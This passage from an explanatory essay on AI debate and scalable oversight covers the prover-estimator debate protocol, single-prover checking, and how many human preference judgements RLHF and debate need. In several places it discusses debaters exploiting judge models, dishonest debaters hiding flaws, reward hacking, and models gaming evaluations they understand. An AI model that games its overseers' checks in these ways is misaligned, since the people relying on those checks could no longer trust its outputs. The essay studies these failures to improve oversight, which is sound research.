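2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the question into a fixed number of smaller claims, q, that together determine its answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
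4. The protocol draws answers to the smaller claims at random from Bob's probabilities, and works out what they imply for the question. If they point in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses. If not, she pays him.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with that claim as the question.
6. At the bottom, a person answers the last claim, and this answer takes the place of the random draw.

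Step 4 tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gives the question a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the smaller claims imply 80%. If Alice has said that 30% is too low, she gains 0.7 when the draw is true and loses 0.3 when it is false. On average she gains 0.5, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

Suppose Alice's argument has one hidden flaw among 1,000 steps. She divides it into ten parts, then each part into ten, and so on for three levels. Bob is sure that her conclusion is false but doesn't know which part contains the flaw. He can say that exactly one of the ten parts is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This makes each part 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with his certainty that the conclusion is false. Alice picks a part, most likely a sound one, and Bob's estimate for it is ten percentage points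 too low. The error shrinks to one point at the next level and a tenth of a point at the last, so Alice has almost nothing to gain by correcting him. She has also lost her first reward, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right.

An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob gives low probabilities to true claims, she follows one of those claims down through the levels of the debate. Bob then either switches to accurate probabilities, which contradict his earlier ones, or keeps giving inaccurate ones until a person contradicts him. The rewards grow with each level, so Alice gains more when Bob is caught than she lost before.

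But Bob could use the figures from the hidden-flaw example against a sound argument. He could declare its conclusion false, call each of the ten parts 90% likely to be true, and be off by only a tenth of a point when a person checks. Nothing in the debate would distinguish the sound argument from the flawed one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the argument to be ρ-stable, which means that whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

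If all ten parts have to be true for the conclusion to hold, ρ is 10. Giving each part a 10% chance of being wrong can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, as in the example. But suppose the conclusion holds as long as any six of the ten parts are true, and all ten are in fact true. Then at least five have to be wrong to overturn it. If each part is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of wrong parts is 10ε, so the chance of five or more is at most 10ε/5, or 2ε, and ρ is 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, whatever the number of studies.

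Each debate ends with one question to a person, but a single debate usually gives little information about whether Alice was honest. In an ordinary recursive debate with q claims at each of d levels, Bob finds a hidden flaw about once in q^d debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal. With ten claims at each of three levels, ordinary recursive debate needs about 1,000 debates. If any six of the ten claims are enough at every level, ρ is 2 and prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 2³, or 8, debates. If all ten claims have to hold, ρ is 10 and it needs on the order of 1,000, so it saves no human judgements.

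Contracts in which every clause matters are therefore as hard to handle here as they were with the noisy protocol of 2023. Mathematical proofs are just as hard, because one false step is enough to ruin the result. For proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could supply versions that a computer can check, and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. When an argument isn't stable, the protocol tends to reject it, so a dishonest Alice still loses on average but an honest one may lose too.

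The theorem has other limits. Alice has to know the right answer to every smaller claim her division produces. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still get a particular debate wrong. The computation Bob needs grows with 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody would have during training, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that ordinary training would produce him.

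The June 2025 version of the result defined stability in terms of the probability of one claim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision uses the probability of each claim on its own. In a comment on the post that announced the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes's view seems right for arguments in which every step matters, since the protocol can't distinguish the sound ones from the flawed ones.

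### Doing without the second debater

The protocols so far need two debaters of similar ability, at least one with a reason to be honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on this, and ask whether a judge could question a single AI system instead. Complexity theorists have long known that one powerful but untrustworthy prover can prove anything in PSPACE to a weak judge. But those proofs need an exact description of the computation, which isn't available for human judgement. The standard theorems fail when part of the computation is a black box, which is one reason theorists turned to debate.

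Chen and colleagues recover part of what is lost by assuming that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. Their most economical protocol for this case has four steps:

1. The prover does the whole task and lists every question of human judgement, with the answer it expects.
2. It sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change an entry later.
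3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that, with these answers, the instructions lead to the result it claims.
4. The judge asks to see a few entries chosen at random, and people answer those questions themselves.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. For ε = 1%, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a wrong one, and for ε = 10%, 29 are enough. As in debate, the number of checks does not depend on the length of the list. This guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have protocols that work against unlimited provers, but the number of human judgements then grows with the number of stages at which one judgement depends on earlier ones.

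For stable arguments, one prover does about as well as two debaters. In the earlier example, the argument has ten claims at each of three levels, any six of which are enough. Overturning the conclusion requires at least five claims to fail at each level, so at least 125 (5 × 5 × 5) of the 1,000 basic judgements must fail. With 23 random checks, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is on a similar scale to prover-estimator debate, which needed on the order of eight debates with one human judgement each. A second debater still saves other work, because the debaters follow only one path through the argument, while a single prover has to carry out all 1,000 steps and list the results.

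A second debater, Bob, helps most when one wrong step matters and he can find it. If one bad clause spoils a contract of 1,000 clauses, Bob names it and a person checks it. A judge with a single prover has to check clauses at random, and needs to check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding the bad one. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can avoid this for every computation. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the judge has to check them all.

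Chen and colleagues reduce the number to one query, even for tasks that aren't robust, when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a type of formula. Two different formulas of this type agree at very few points, so comparing the prover's answers with the oracle at one random point almost always exposes a lie. This may be useful for checking work against a database, which can be converted into such a formula, but it's hard to see how it would apply to a person's opinions. Even if the opinions fit such a formula, the random point would almost never correspond to a question a person could understand.

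Later work mainly reduces the computing required. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) lets the judge return the prover to an earlier state and continue from there. This is possible when the judge controls the machine the prover runs on. The honest prover then needs time proportional to the time the original task takes. Like the protocol with the cryptographic fingerprint, this method applies to tasks whose result holds even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong.

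Random checking becomes much harder if the person doing the checks sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider an organiser who has to decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks them at random, getting each check right 90% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict below 5%, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. One failed check leads to rejection, so if the organiser raises false alarms on one check in ten, a schedule without conflicts has almost no chance of passing. A second AI system that had found the conflict could point to the two entries that clash. The organiser would then make one comparison, with a 90% chance of getting it right, or three people could make it independently and their majority would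 be right about 97% of the time.

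## The case that human judgements are already cheap without debate

On one view, direct human judging already needs so little data about goals, compared with the text and practice that AI systems learn from, that reducing this data further would make little difference. The reason to use debate would then be to improve the judgements rather than to reduce their number.

### An hour of comparisons for a backflip

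Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that people can convey a goal with few direct judgements. They trained systems on seven Atari video games and hid the score, so a system could learn a game's aim only from people's comparisons. For each game, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips while the system practised for 50 million timesteps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 timesteps a second. Each pair showed 50 timesteps in total, so the contractors saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the play. An average comparison took three to five seconds, and the longest experiments needed about five hours of the contractors' time.

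In eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of training on the true reward with 700 human comparisons. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. On Atari games, some of their systems matched or beat ordinary training on the real score, but one never got past the first level of Qbert.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the judge model alone, without any debate, had cut the feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for a training run cost about $25. Each comparison therefore cost less than a cent, and halving the number of comparisons would have saved about $18 out of $61. They concluded that further reductions were already bringing diminishing returns.

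The number was small partly because people kept judging throughout training. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the judge model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, systems sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The goals were also simple. In Pong, the contractors had to favour hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from getting past the player's own, and they needed only five minutes of playing a game to prepare. A few thousand comparisons can therefore be enough for a goal that is short to describe and easy to recognise, but this doesn't show how many a more complicated goal would take.

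### Machines as judges

Developers now train language models on a much larger scale, and much of that training uses no preferences. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert describes the clearest public account of how developers train a reasoning model, which is the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's paper on its own model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek-AI first trained a version called R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems with answers that a program can check. The reward did not use human preferences. Training took 10,400 steps with 512 attempted solutions each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

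R1 itself also had to be helpful and harmless, which a program cannot check, so DeepSeek-AI trained a judge model for each. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. The safety model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. In describing these data, DeepSeek-AI doesn't make clear whether people or a model did the labelling. DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer may lead to reward hacking.

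With AI feedback of this kind, a developer can also give the judging model a list of written principles, sometimes called a constitution, and ask which of two answers fits them better. People then only write the principles and perhaps check some of the verdicts, so a few pages of text can replace tens of thousands of comparisons. But the judging model learned its standards from human writing and its earlier training, so DeepSeek-AI still relied indirectly on human judgement even though it needed no new human comparisons for its 66,000 pairs.

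A machine judge also passes its mistakes on to the data it labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses two earlier datasets that GPT-4 labelled. On one benchmark, GPT-4 picked the better answer 86% of the time, well behind the best judge models trained on careful human labels. GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own answers.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that the balance between human and AI feedback in the leading laboratories' latest models is not publicly known. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, he adds that outsiders cannot check whether a closed laboratory's model reflects the specification given to its annotators. So even where written principles have replaced labels, there is little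 public evidence about how well they work.

### What human comparisons cost

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences that Lambert knows of. Wang and colleagues built the newest from 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each comparison and justified their choice in a sentence or two, giving at least 121,000 judgements in total. More than 6,400 people took part.

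This is a lot of work, but the resulting dataset is small compared with the text that a language model learns to predict in pretraining. An average comparison is about 6,000 characters long, including both answers and the conversation before them, so the whole dataset has about 244 million characters, or roughly 60 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). That is 0.006% of a pretraining corpus of one trillion tokens.

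Prices are harder to find. Lambert says a small contract with a data company costs about $500,000 for six weeks of deliveries, and he expects teams to throw out much of the early data because of poor quality. He doesn't say how many comparisons the money buys. If it bought 40,000, each would cost $12.50, about 1,700 times as much as in 2017. Even so, the contract would add only 0.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

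### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers can also reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them better. The usual method, offline RLHF, collects all the comparisons before training the judge model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested an alternative at Google DeepMind on Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. It works like this:

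1. The language model writes sixteen answers to a prompt.
2. A hundred small networks inside the judge model each predict which answer in every pair would win.
3. The algorithm picks the pair on which these predictions differ most.
4. A judge compares the two answers. After every 64 verdicts, the judge model and the language model both update.

One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The algorithm chose the answers "positive" and "Neutral." for comparison. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the judge model would have learned almost nothing from a verdict between those two.

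This method matched offline RLHF with 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match offline RLHF with a billion, but this projection extrapolates the offline results to 5,000 times as many comparisons as they tested.

The experiment simulated all the human choices, using a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This model drew each choice from the same formula that the judge models assume, which real people may not follow. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that in most of their robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones. The tenfold saving could therefore be smaller with real people.

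Still, the result means that an advantage over offline RLHF alone isn't good evidence that debate's arguments saved any human judgements. If debate could match these systems with 50,000 judgements, it would need a quarter as many as offline RLHF, but more than twice as many as well-chosen direct comparisons.

Other work also suggests that developers collect more data than they need. *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling* (2024) reports that a model trained on less than 10% of an alignment dataset performed about as well as one trained on all of it. But researchers don't regard the problem as solved. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes human feedback as expensive and says that offline methods use it inefficiently. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang,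 2026) still calls choosing informative comparisons a foundational challenge.

| Case | Judgements of what people want | Who judged | Practice or price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 comparisons | Contractors | 50 million timesteps; about $36 per 5,000 comparisons | Christiano and colleagues |
| R1-Zero, 2025 | None | A program checked answers | About 5.3 million attempts | *DeepSeek-R1* |
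| R1, helpfulness | 66,000 pairs | DeepSeek-V3 | Preference rewards in 400 of the last 1,700 steps | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1, safety | 106,000 labelled answers | Unclear | Same 400 steps | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Three to five people each | Price not disclosed | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma experiment, 2026 | Under 20,000 comparisons | Simulated people | Matched 200,000 offline comparisons | Asghari and colleagues |
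| Small commercial contract | Not disclosed | People | About $500,000 | Lambert |
| Latest leading models | Not disclosed | People and AI; balance not disclosed | Not disclosed | Lambert |

### Concepts the model already has

These numbers may be low because a language model doesn't have to learn what people value from human feedback. Before anyone compares its answers, the model has already learned to predict reviews, complaints, advice columns and arguments about right and wrong. Predicting such text is easier for a model that represents what people like and object to. Feedback then mainly determines which of these concepts the model acts on.

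After pretraining, the travel company's assistant may have separate concepts for a trip the customer will enjoy, a trip the customer will book, and the most expensive trip the customer will accept. If there are 1,000 such candidates and exactly one is what the company wants, the theorem that gave 1,450 examples for a rule of 100 bits gives about 200 for the same accuracy and confidence. With a million candidates, it gives about 340. If the company can find comparisons that each rule out half the remaining candidates, and nobody makes a mistake, ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 candidates and twenty for a million.

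The calculation assumes that the right concept is among the candidates, and the evidence for that is indirect. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) on training without human labels. Their method searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and are each easy to predict from the rest. Training on these labels worked almost as well as ordinary supervised training. That would be hard to explain unless the model already had something close to the right concept.

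Consistency doesn't guarantee that the model has picked the right concept, though. A model could label every claim by whether most people would agree with it, and might do so about as consistently as if it were labelling for truth. AISI says it is an open question whether such training could correct a model that started out misaligned. It also notes that earlier consistency methods often failed to give judge models a useful signal.

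### Whether the number will stay small

If pretraining supplies the concepts, developers should need less goal data as models improve, since larger pretrained models generally learn a task from fewer examples. Careful labels may matter only in the last few rounds of training, after models have learned the details of each task from data that are easier to collect. Models could also do most of the reasoning about how an answer would affect people. In the extreme case, a model would learn how people evaluate answers without any labels, and would then need only a handful of judgements to adopt the outcome of that evaluation as its goal. A handful could be enough because the instruction to do what people intend contains very little information for a model that already understands it.

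A reward is a single number that conveys little about what was good or bad, so a system that starts from scratch may need tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn a simple video game. But a judge model can supply those rewards, as one did in 2017, so this mostly increases the performance data needed and is a weaker reason to expect the number of human judgements to grow.

However large a model is, people have to give it enough information to distinguish the goal they want from the alternatives. Training that relies on the model's own reasoning may be unstable. If a model has full details of how people will evaluate it, it may also exploit the evaluation more easily, and hiding those details won't help for long if the model can infer them. Developers might therefore prefer to supervise particular tasks directly. As tasks become harder and more specialised, people will have to specify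 more, and pretraining can't supply a preference that nobody has written down.

Developers can closely examine each of a few thousand judgements and perhaps involve the public in choosing them, but with millions they have to delegate, train raters and guard against sabotage. A developer willing to spend 1% of a $1 billion training run on feedback could buy twenty contracts of the size Lambert describes, but money alone may not remove the need for this extra work.

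David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that all the available human labour could supply enough feedback for robust alignment. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he describes what he takes to be the field's default view, that sample efficiency is not a concern. On that view, developers could in the limit pay everyone to give feedback, and in practice a few thousand samples or a constitution seem good enough. Krueger wants developers to concentrate on simpler behaviours that people feel able to judge without AI help. He expects that making even these behaviours safe will require better sample efficiency, because human labour is limited.

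Krueger gives no estimate, but the number of judgements needed depends heavily on the word "robust". A few thousand judgements might produce good answers to ordinary requests and still miss a rare failure. If a system behaves badly in one conversation in 100,000, people would have to review about 300,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours. The review would take far less time if people knew which kinds of conversation were likely to produce the failure.

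### When people judge badly

Human judgements are cheapest on tasks where people can easily recognise a better result. Contractors could see within seconds which Atari clip went better, and 5,000 of their verdicts cost $36. That price is a poor guide to the cost of judging a long computer program or a scientific analysis. If an expert needed ten hours, at $100 an hour, to find out whether a program had a hidden fault, 5,000 verdicts would cost $5 million.

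The HelpSteer data show some of this difference. More than half the comparisons involve science, programming or languages other than English, and the annotators for these needed a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency in the language. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest models available to do the labelling. Wang and colleagues also discarded comparisons on which even the three closest ratings were far apart, because the task seemed too subjective or the annotators had missed something. The 40,476 remaining comparisons are therefore those on which people more or less agreed.

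Pretraining doesn't remove the difficulty either. A model may have one concept for programs that are correct and another for programs that look correct to an expert. The two give the same answer in nearly every easy case, so thousands of easily obtained labels may fail to tell them apart. They differ when a program has a fault the expert would miss. If the expert judges such a program without help, the label is evidence for the wrong concept. AISI warns that a judge model trained on flawed human judgements can learn to systematically approve subtly incorrect or harmful answers.

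There is good evidence that little human feedback is enough for ordinary requests, but it doesn't extend to answers that are too hard for people to compare. Asghari and colleagues themselves expect comparisons to become too hard for people as AI systems give more complex answers. They suggest that an AI system could help by explaining why one answer is better, for example through debate. Their algorithm could then choose which explanations or debates a person should judge.

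## The case that the burden stays or grows

Debate may take as many human judgements as direct judging, or more, even if it helps people judge answers they could not compare unaided. The judge model might have to be very good before training can start. Debate between AI systems also cannot supply a preference that only people know. The debates change as the debaters improve, and a poor judge might make debate harmful.

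### A judge as good as a person

Self-play needs a judge model from the start. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving worried that if this model had to reach human level, developers would have to align it with human values before they could use it to align the debaters, which he called a "problematic bootstrapping issue".

If he is right to worry, debate would not reduce the human feedback needed to specify goals. By the time a judge model knows what people want about as well as a person does, the developers have already collected the judgements they need, and that judge could score answers directly. Debate might still improve the answers, because the debaters would point out flaws that a human-level judge misses.

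Irving replied that the judge may not need to be that good, because checking one statement in a debate against the next is easier than carrying out a long piece of reasoning. Irving and colleagues give an example from a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what the technical terms mean can still see that Alice is wrong.

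In theory, a judge who can follow only three statements at a time can still judge a debate of 100 statements. But Irving and colleagues find this kind of judging less natural and think people may make more mistakes at it. It also requires the opponent to find the step that fails, which obfuscated arguments prevent.

Checking consistency helps a judge evaluate the reasoning in a debate but not the claims about values. In the vacation debate, the claim that this person prefers too hot to too cold is just as consistent if the person hates heat, so the judge model needs evidence about the person to pick the right winner. Irving's reply therefore reduces the skill a judge needs, much of which language models now get from pretraining anyway, but not the evidence it needs about what people want.

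### What only people can supply

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same is true of a preference a person has never expressed. Debaters can tell the judge what a hotel costs or what happens if the customer misses a connection. But if neither has evidence about whether she would rather see glaciers or temples, they can't find out by arguing.

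The amount of feedback people must give depends on how orderly their preferences are. Suppose a customer ranks ten destinations in an arbitrary order, so that no part of the ranking gives a clue to the rest. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Finding the right one takes at least 22 yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison may rule out no more than half of the remaining orders, and 21 comparisons can distinguish only about 2.1 million. For n objects, *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) puts the number on the order of n log n, unless the ranking has further structure.

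Debate appears to do much better. Irving and colleagues note that if the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate can find the best one with a single comparison. Bob wins if he can name a better destination than Alice, so Alice has to open with the best one. Without debaters, finding the best of ten takes nine comparisons, because each of the other nine has to lose at least once. But Alice can only open with the customer's favourite if she knows what it is. She must have learned it from earlier judgements or from other evidence, such as the customer's past bookings. The count of one comparison covers only the check within the debate and leaves out the data Alice needed to choose her opening.

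The company needs fewer comparisons if the customer's preferences follow a rule. Suppose she cares only about warmth and cost, and would pay a fixed amount between $0 and $32 for each extra degree. The company first asks whether she would pay $160 more for a trip that is ten degrees warmer, and so learns whether the amount is above or below $16. Each further question can halve the range again, so five comparisons narrow it to a range of $1.

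Six well-chosen comparisons between the actual destinations would then settle the order of all ten. They form 45 pairs, and each pair changes order at no more than one figure, so at most 46 rankings are possible instead of 3.6 million. This reduction comes from the structure of the preferences and from asking good questions, and it doesn't require debate. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* proves a similar result, also without debate, for n objects in d-dimensional space whose ranking is determined by distances. On the order of d log n comparisons are enough if each choice of pair takes account of the earlier answers, but almost every possible comparison is needed if the pairs are chosen at random.

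Debate could help when the company doesn't know the rule behind a customer's preferences. One debater might claim that she values each extra degree of warmth at $20 and cares about nothing else. If that is false, the other debater can look for two trips that the rule puts in the wrong order, and the customer only has to compare those two. But debate can only reveal a rule if there is one and the debaters can guess it from what they know about this customer or people like her. If her favourite destination is the town where she grew up, she may have to tell them.

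Developers could also test a guessed rule without a debate by asking the customer for direct comparisons. Debate therefore requires fewer human judgements only if the debaters find better rules or more informative exceptions than an algorithm that chooses the comparisons would.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* that people will have to keep providing input, because human values change and an AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations. A commenter called Charlie replied that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, and that if an AI system can predict the committee's verdict accurately, the committee doesn't need to meet.

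Bridgers answered that people would still have to check whether the prediction was accurate. This is a good answer, but testing a prediction can take far fewer judgements than training a system from scratch. As with random checks on a single prover, 299 random cases without a mistake give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% on cases of that kind. The developers would have to repeat the test as values changed or new kinds of case came up, so the number of judgements can't fall to zero, but it could become small with or without debate.

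### Arguments that the judge model has not seen

A judge model trained on early debates may be less accurate on later ones, because debaters improve by finding new arguments that win. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell say the questions developers ask people have to change as a system learns new kinds of action. Otherwise, the judge model has no relevant data to generalise from. The 2017 Pong systems had a similar problem when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start.

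Direct judging has this problem too, since a system's answers change as it improves. In debate, the arguments change as well, and debaters gain reward by finding arguments that the judge model wrongly accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that, with current models, debaters exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Word limits prevented this in those experiments, but they can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

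Checking whether the judge model is still accurate also takes human judgements. Suppose people judge 100 of the travel company's debates after every 100,000 practice games, and the company compares their verdicts with the model's. Over a million games, this takes 1,000 judgements on top of the 2,000 that the company started with. Each check estimates the model's rate of agreement with people to within about ten percentage points. If agreement falls, the company has to collect new verdicts to retrain the model.

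New arguments don't always require new verdicts, though. A novice counts the score of a Go game in the same way whether the players are beginners or experts, and if every debate ended in an equally simple check, the judge model could stay accurate however clever the debaters became. But a stronger travel debater might raise considerations that never came up in the first 2,000 debates, such as the risk of a hurricane or the effect of tourism on local rents. The customer may then have to provide new information about how much these matter to her.

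Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considered whether training AI systems by debate would be practical. He found the success of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft encouraging, but none of those games needs a human judge. Relying on human judges greatly reduces the number of debates a system can train on, so it has to learn more from each one. At five minutes per debate, for example, judging a million debates would take one person about 42 years of full-time work.

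Hubinger noted that a judge model might solve this but could raise safety and competitiveness concerns of its own. At the travel company, people would judge only the first 2,000 debates, which would take about 167 hours instead of 42 years. The company would depend on the model to judge the other 998,000 accurately.

The version of debate that Hubinger assessed might also be harder to learn to judge. Its debaters can inspect each other's networks and win by showing that the opponent is being deceptive. Hubinger points out that debaters would need examples of catching deception to learn this, and that producing those examples seems to require deceptive models, which developers are trying to avoid. A judge model would presumably need such examples too, so this kind of goal data could be scarce even if human time were plentiful.

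### Judges who make debate worse

Extra judgements are only useful if the judges are good enough. Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to correct the bias when someone points it out may reach unbiased verdicts. A judge who likes having the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and may end up more biased than without a debate. They therefore suggest that debate may work only for judges above some threshold of ability.

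A small difference between judges could have a large effect. Suppose debaters can only be honest or dishonest, and the honest ones win 55% of debates against the dishonest ones. Training then rewards honesty more often, so the debaters become more honest. If a slightly worse judge lets the honest side win only 45%, training makes the debaters less honest. This could happen when developers collect less human feedback about goals. Human judges might produce the 55%, while a judge model trained on too few of their verdicts produces the 45%.

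Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition". Debate could work only partly across a wide range of judge ability, and the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. In his slides for a talk, *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), Irving called the idea mostly an educated guess. He had tried to derive it from mathematical models of debate but had not reached a satisfactory result.

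Irving also felt that humans were close to the threshold and asked whether that would be a coincidence. As a possible explanation, he suggested that life evolved slowly for about four billion years and then humans took over the world within about 70,000 years, perhaps because they had just passed a similar threshold in reasoning. This explanation is speculative and doesn't cover the moral judgement that Irving also counts as part of the threshold.

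If people judge debates correctly only slightly more than half the time, developers may need several judgements for each verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among judges. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time, but 2,000 debates then take 22,000 judgements. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so the extra judgements make the verdicts worse.

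Finding or training better judges may be cheaper. Irving and Askell compare judging with forecasting, where brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. A few hundred verdicts from trained judges might then be more useful than several thousand from untrained ones. Irving's slides also list better sample complexity as a way to get further above the threshold, presumably because a judge model that learns more from each verdict would imitate human judges more closely.

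Recent experiments with AI judges give the threshold idea some support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming and logic problems to compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer. Debate helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the ones with the most capable models. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, which had weaker judges, debate neither helped nor hurt, and the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken.

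*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Debate may have made Claude Sonnet 4 a worse judge, but the fall narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance and could be chance. Because the two judges were about equally accurate before the debates, any threshold between them must depend on how well a judge handles arguments, not on its accuracy without them. Developers would then have to test judges on debates, since accuracy on direct questions would not show which judges debate helps.

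### When people want different things

A company with many customers has to learn how their preferences differ. Irving and Askell expect people to disagree about what is good or bad even if they know all the facts and have unlimited time to think. A debate can settle how long expedited passport service takes, but some customers will still prefer a quiet week and others a busy one.

Suppose a company wants to know how its customers divide on some question. If they split 60–40, measuring the split to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 answers. Better arguments don't reduce that number, because the company wants to know the split. If measuring each customer's trade-off between warmth and cost takes five comparisons, and one customer's answers don't help predict another's, 1,000 customers need 5,000 comparisons. Fewer are needed if customers resemble each other, but that is also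 true when people judge directly, without debate.

The result can also depend on what people vote on, a problem that Irving raised in the Future of Life Institute interview. Suppose three friends will go to Bali only if the trip is both affordable and safe. Ana thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is only affordable, and Carla thinks it is only safe. If they vote on each step of the argument, they agree by two votes to one that the trip is affordable, and by the same margin that it is safe, so they should go. If they vote on the trip itself, they reject it by two votes to one. Asking the friends again won't resolve this, so the developers have to decide which procedure represents what the group wants.

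The arguments in a debate can affect what people say they want. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can influence how a judge interprets it, even when the verdict is correct. A customer might choose Bali after a debate about beaches and Alaska after a debate about glaciers. A single verdict then depends as much on the choice of topic as on the customer, and the company might need several debates to learn what it expected to learn from one direct question.

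However, an AI system doesn't have to resolve every disagreement. Irving and Askell suggest that it could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave the question to further human deliberation. Irving and colleagues would also let a debater win by admitting ignorance if it can justify doing so. For example, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

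This could save the developers from collecting judgements on questions that have no agreed answer. But further deliberation is also human work, and Irving acknowledged that his approach assumes it is safe to decide slowly. In his example, a driver whose brakes have failed must choose left or right at once. Debaters might also say they don't know too often. Developers would notice if this made debate useless, but they might not notice a debater giving a confident answer when it should have said it didn't know.

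### What would settle the question

Debate's effect on the burden depends partly on whether a debate improves a human judgement enough to make up for the extra time it takes. Experiments could measure this.

The amount of human feedback needed also depends on whether a judge model stays accurate while the debaters train against it. If the travel company's 2,000 verdicts are enough for a million practice games, it can improve its assistant with little more human feedback, but the burden grows with the debaters' ability if the company needs another 2,000 verdicts each time they become noticeably better.

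If people can already judge answers to a task directly, and 1,000 comparisons are enough to train a good assistant, debate can save at most 1,000 judgements. It saves none if people still have to make those comparisons to teach the judge model what they like.

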